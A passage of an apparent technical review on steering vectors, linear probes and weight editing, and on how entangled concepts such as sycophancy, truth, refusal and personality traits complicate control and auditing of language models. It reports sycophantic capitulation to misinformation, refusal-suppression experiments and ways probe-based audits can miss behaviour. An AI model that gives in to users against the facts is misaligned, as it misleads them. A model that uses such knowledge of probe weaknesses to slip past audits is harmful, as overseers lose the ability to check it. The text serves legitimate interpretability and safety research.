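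A harder set of questions tests agreement more fairly, because 49.8% of the unsteered answers agreed with misinformation, which left room for sycophantic agreement to rise or fall. The sycophantic vector changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as genuine agreement, and the genuine vector changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as sycophantic agreement. In multi-turn conversations, the sycophantic vector made Qwen give in to the user 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector, but the two had similar effects on how often it changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals). The two kinds of agreement are at least partly separable, though much less cleanly than the controlled results suggest.

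Sycophantic agreement may itself have distinct components. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared cases where a model gives in on a fact with cases where it abandons a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They had users push back after the model's first answer and trained linear probes to detect when it gave in.

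| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The steering vectors for the two subtypes had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Two concepts can therefore share a direction in one model but not in another, so developers can't assume that a result from one model holds in another.

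In Llama, steering with separate vectors reduced sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for one vector computed from both. Some of this gain could come from having two strengths to adjust, which gave Baez and colleagues many more settings to choose from. Splitting the single vector at random into two parts and tuning both would test this.

### Character traits

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports the cosines between its vectors for the Big Five traits. The cosine is 0.68 between openness and extraversion and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism, while conscientiousness and extraversion are almost orthogonal at 0.04. The ten cosines average 0.01, but their average magnitude is 0.39.

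*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports a mean cosine between traits of about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B. The paper calls the traits weakly correlated on average and treats adding their vectors as a reasonable first approximation. But strong positive and negative overlaps can cancel in such an average. *ORBIT* gives cosines of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic" at one layer. Adding two vectors of length 1 to an activation raises the reading along each by 1 plus their cosine, so the traits in the first pair get about half the intended change and those in the second get nearly one and a half times as much as intended.

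Personality traits can also overlap with safety behaviour. *Persona Non Grata* reports that in one model, the conscientiousness vector pointed away from refusal more than any other Big Five vector, and the neuroticism vector was the only one that pointed towards it. A developer who made an assistant more diligent could unintentionally make it less cautious.

Trait vectors can be usable even when they overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) finds that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions, and suggests that this is because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive. It reports that the side effects of such overlaps are predictable enough for adding and subtracting trait vectors to work.

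Side effects can also be lopsided. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy alone, its sycophancy score fell by 39 percentage points and its warmth score by 35. Steering towards warmth alone raised warmth by 4.5 points and changed sycophancy by only half a point, although the angle between the two vectors is the same in both cases. The warmth vector was much weaker, but even relative to its main effect, its side effect was about an eighth as large as the sycophancy vector's.

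### Truth, confidence and approval

A probe trained to detect truth can instead learn something correlated with it. Suppose A is whether a statement is true and B is whether people approve of it, with the same proportions as in the running example. A probe that reads only approval gets 80% of statements right, and that score doesn't reveal that it will do worse on other data. Its accuracy falls to 50% if the four combinations of truth and approval are equally common, and to 20% on texts where popular statements are usually false.

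In Vennemeyer and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, the relationship between agreement and truth reverses from one question set to another. In the controlled questions, almost every claim that the unsteered model agreed with was true. In the harder set, 49.8% of answers agreed with a false claim and 6.2% with a true one, so about nine in ten of the claims it agreed with were false. A probe that had learned to recognize agreement would therefore appear to detect true claims very well on the first set, but most of the claims it labeled true on the second would be false.

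Confidence is harder to separate from truth, because models tend to be surer of what they know. Vennemeyer and colleagues excluded questions that the model could not answer, so as not to mistake ignorance for sycophancy. Their controlled data therefore contain few uncertain answers, too few to tell whether the model's uncertainty also affects activation along the direction for sycophantic agreement. Testing this would require some questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, and others that it answers correctly but hesitantly.

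*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that testing a direction on data like its training data is often misleading, because the direction may depend on particular words or sentence structures. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tests for this by removing suspected shortcuts from steering vectors. Removing twelve shortcut directions left a vector built from task instructions with 32% of its effect on how much risk a model took, and one built from the model's own choices with 74%. The instruction-based vector had worked largely through cues about quantities.

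The remaining 32% could understate how much of that vector concerned risk. Larger sums may be part of what makes a choice risky, and removing an estimated shortcut can also remove part of the concept, as orthogonalizing against a contaminated estimate does in case 1. The paper also found that the two vectors kept 97% and 92% of their effects on a model's choices after removal of the directions that changed what the model said about its risk-taking. A developer who checks only a model's description of itself could therefore miss a change in its behaviour.

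### Benchmarks of side effects

Studies of one pair of concepts miss effects on behaviours they don't measure. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models with five methods and measured side effects on 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered the models to reduce hallucination and bias, and to suppress refusals as a test of robustness.

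Side effects were common. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation worsened the most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%, though the effect was negligible in one model. Steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average.

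Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause but say they have not tested it. Two of their results point to other causes as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination had opposite effects on another kind. The model and the target were the same, so the difference must have come from how each method estimated or applied its vector. Social behaviours were also vulnerable across models, whereas accidental overlap between unrelated concepts should vary from one model to the next. Refusing a request and contradicting a user both involve not giving people what they want, so it may be useful for a model to represent them together.

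The benchmark's two measures should be read separately. Effectiveness is the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that steering closes. Entanglement, the paper's measure of side effects, is the root-mean-square change in the other scores, counting improvements as well as losses. Raising an accuracy of 95% to 96% closes a fifth of the gap, so effectiveness is 0.2. If the other scores change by 2.5 points, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is 8, which is better than most in the study, even though steering changed the other scores more than the target score. This may be why some methods had high ratios for bias despite barely reducing it.

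Conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt resembles examples of the target concept, gave better results for refusal and hallucination. It did badly for bias because the bias prompts were so similar to ordinary ones that the method intervened too often. Choosing when to steer protects unrelated prompts, but it doesn't prevent side effects when two correlated concepts appear in the same prompt, where those effects are most likely.

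Side effects may also help predict when steering will backfire. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) recorded which parts of Gemma 3 12B responded to examples of neighbouring behaviours, such as overclaiming and conceding. The researchers used these responses to distinguish, with an AUROC of 0.72, cases where steering corrected the model from cases where it did harm. This is well above chance but too low to rely on for individual medical answers.

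### Editing weights

Developers can also change a model's knowledge or behavior by editing its weights. A linear step in the model multiplies an input vector k, called a key, by a weight matrix W to produce the output Wk. To change the output for one key by a vector r, developers can add the matrix rpᵀ to W, where p is a vector whose dot product with that key is 1. The output for any other key k′ then changes by r times the dot product of p and k′. The vector p therefore acts like a probe that determines when the edit applies, and the edit has a side effect on every other key whose dot product with p is not zero.

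Suppose the key for the fact we want to change is u = (1, 0) and the key for another fact is v = (0.6, 0.8), as in case 2. The smallest edit uses p = u, and the other fact receives 60% of the change. If we use the separate probe (1, −0.75) instead, the other fact does not change. Choosing the probe this way applies a null-space constraint, which restricts an edit to directions that have a dot product of 0 with every key we want to protect.

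The constraint protects only the keys on the list. The smallest edit would have left a third fact with the key (0, 1) unchanged, but the constrained edit changes it by −0.75r. If we protect that key too, no edit is possible, because no nonzero vector in a plane is orthogonal to two different directions.

Real models have the same problem, since the keys for a large sample of facts vary at least a little in every direction. AlphaEdit, a 2024 method for language models by Fang and colleagues, therefore makes its edits along the directions in which the sampled keys vary least. These edits leave typical facts almost unchanged, but they can alter an unusual fact whose key extends far along one of those directions.

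Null-space constraints also do little to protect other facts about the same subject. Editing methods of this kind usually take the key from the last token of the subject's name, so a company's headquarters, founder and products have nearly the same key. An edit to one is applied to all of them because p does not separate them. Whether editing the headquarters also changes the founder depends on whether later layers read the founder along r, which the constraint does not control.

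An edit should change some related facts. If a developer moves the company's headquarters from Paris to Rome, the model should place the headquarters in Italy but name the same founder. An edit that changed the city and protected the country would leave the model inconsistent. The editor can't tell from the angle between two keys which changes follow from the edit and which are damage, so they have to decide this beforehand and test for both. Related facts can also be hard to separate. *RAVEL* found in its experiments with Paris and Tokyo that no method could change a city's country without also changing its language.

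The same calculation applies to edits meant to make a model safer. If questions about poisoning a person and about poisoning rats have similar keys, an edit that makes the model refuse the first will also affect the second. Protecting a sample of harmless questions from the edit helps only if the sample includes questions as close to the harmful ones as the rat question is.

### Whether shared directions make auditing easier

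Kozlowski and Boutyline point out that overlap may make concepts easier to audit and control. If true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous lie in a space of only a few dimensions, researchers may need only a few measurements instead of hundreds.

In case 2 of the running example, such an audit would miss which concept is present when a text has only one. The direction that A and B have most in common is u + v, and the reading along it is 1.6(a + b). This is 3.2 when both concepts are present, −3.2 when neither is, and 0 when only one is. The reading is therefore unambiguous for the 80% of texts with both concepts or neither, but it doesn't show which concept is present in the other 20%. If A is a harmful request and B is a refusal, the audit can't distinguish harmful requests that the model answered from harmless ones that it refused.

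Auditing can also be simple when concepts don't share a direction. In Llama, Baez and colleagues' combined probe detected both subtypes of sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.92, although the steering vectors for the subtypes were nearly orthogonal. An auditor can therefore monitor several concepts with one probe and, when it gives a positive result, check the separate probes to find out why. This second step would not be possible if the model stored both concepts along one direction.

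### A sequence of tests

Before relying on a vector for concept A, which is correlated with concept B, an analyst should test it on held-out texts with equal numbers of all four combinations (both concepts, only A, only B, and neither). These texts should come from a different source than the ones used to find the vector. The analyst should report how well the vector detects A separately for texts with and without B, since the overall score can be high even if the vector fails in one group. If nobody can find or write examples of one combination, the analyst has no basis for claiming that the vector separates the concepts.

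The next step is to steer and measure both concepts. The starting texts should leave room for each concept to increase and decrease, unlike Vennemeyer and colleagues' controlled questions. Testing several steering strengths is better than testing one, because side effects may appear only at higher strengths. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steers 53 traits at five strengths plus an unsteered baseline, and also steers pairs of traits together. Steering along B and measuring A is also worthwhile, because steering one concept can affect the other much more than the reverse.

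The analyst should then remove the component along B's vector from A's vector and repeat the measurements. The orthogonalized vector often has a weaker effect on A, so the analyst should compare the two versions at strengths that change A equally.

| Raw vector's effect on B | Orthogonalized vector's effect on B | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Opposite direction | The model already reads B separately | Keep the raw vector |
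| Same direction | None | The model reads B along B's vector | Use the orthogonalized vector |
| Same direction | Opposite direction | The estimates contain both concepts | Estimate again from balanced texts |
| Same direction | Same direction | Later layers infer B from A, or the test confuses them | Decide whether the link is worth keeping |

Each row has a counterpart in the running example. In case 2, adding u gives the first row if later layers read B with the separate probe and the second row if they read B along v. In case 1, the contaminated estimates give the third row, and later layers that use A as evidence for B give the fourth. Real results may fall between rows because several causes can operate at once.

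With three or more concepts, researchers sometimes remove from each vector everything it shares with the others. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) does this for three components of empathy, and compares both the cosines and the steering effects before and after. The steering effects are the better guide to whether the components have been separated, because the new vectors shouldn't be expected to be orthogonal to one another. Each is orthogonal to the original versions of the others, not to their new versions. With two vectors, for example, removing each from the other turns a cosine of 0.6 into −0.6.

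All of this needs more data than most steering studies use. With 100 texts in each combination and rates near 50%, the difference between two combinations has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 texts in each. Comparing the same texts with and without steering usually requires fewer, but an analyst with a few hundred texts could still easily miss a side effect of one or two points, like several in the sycophancy experiments.
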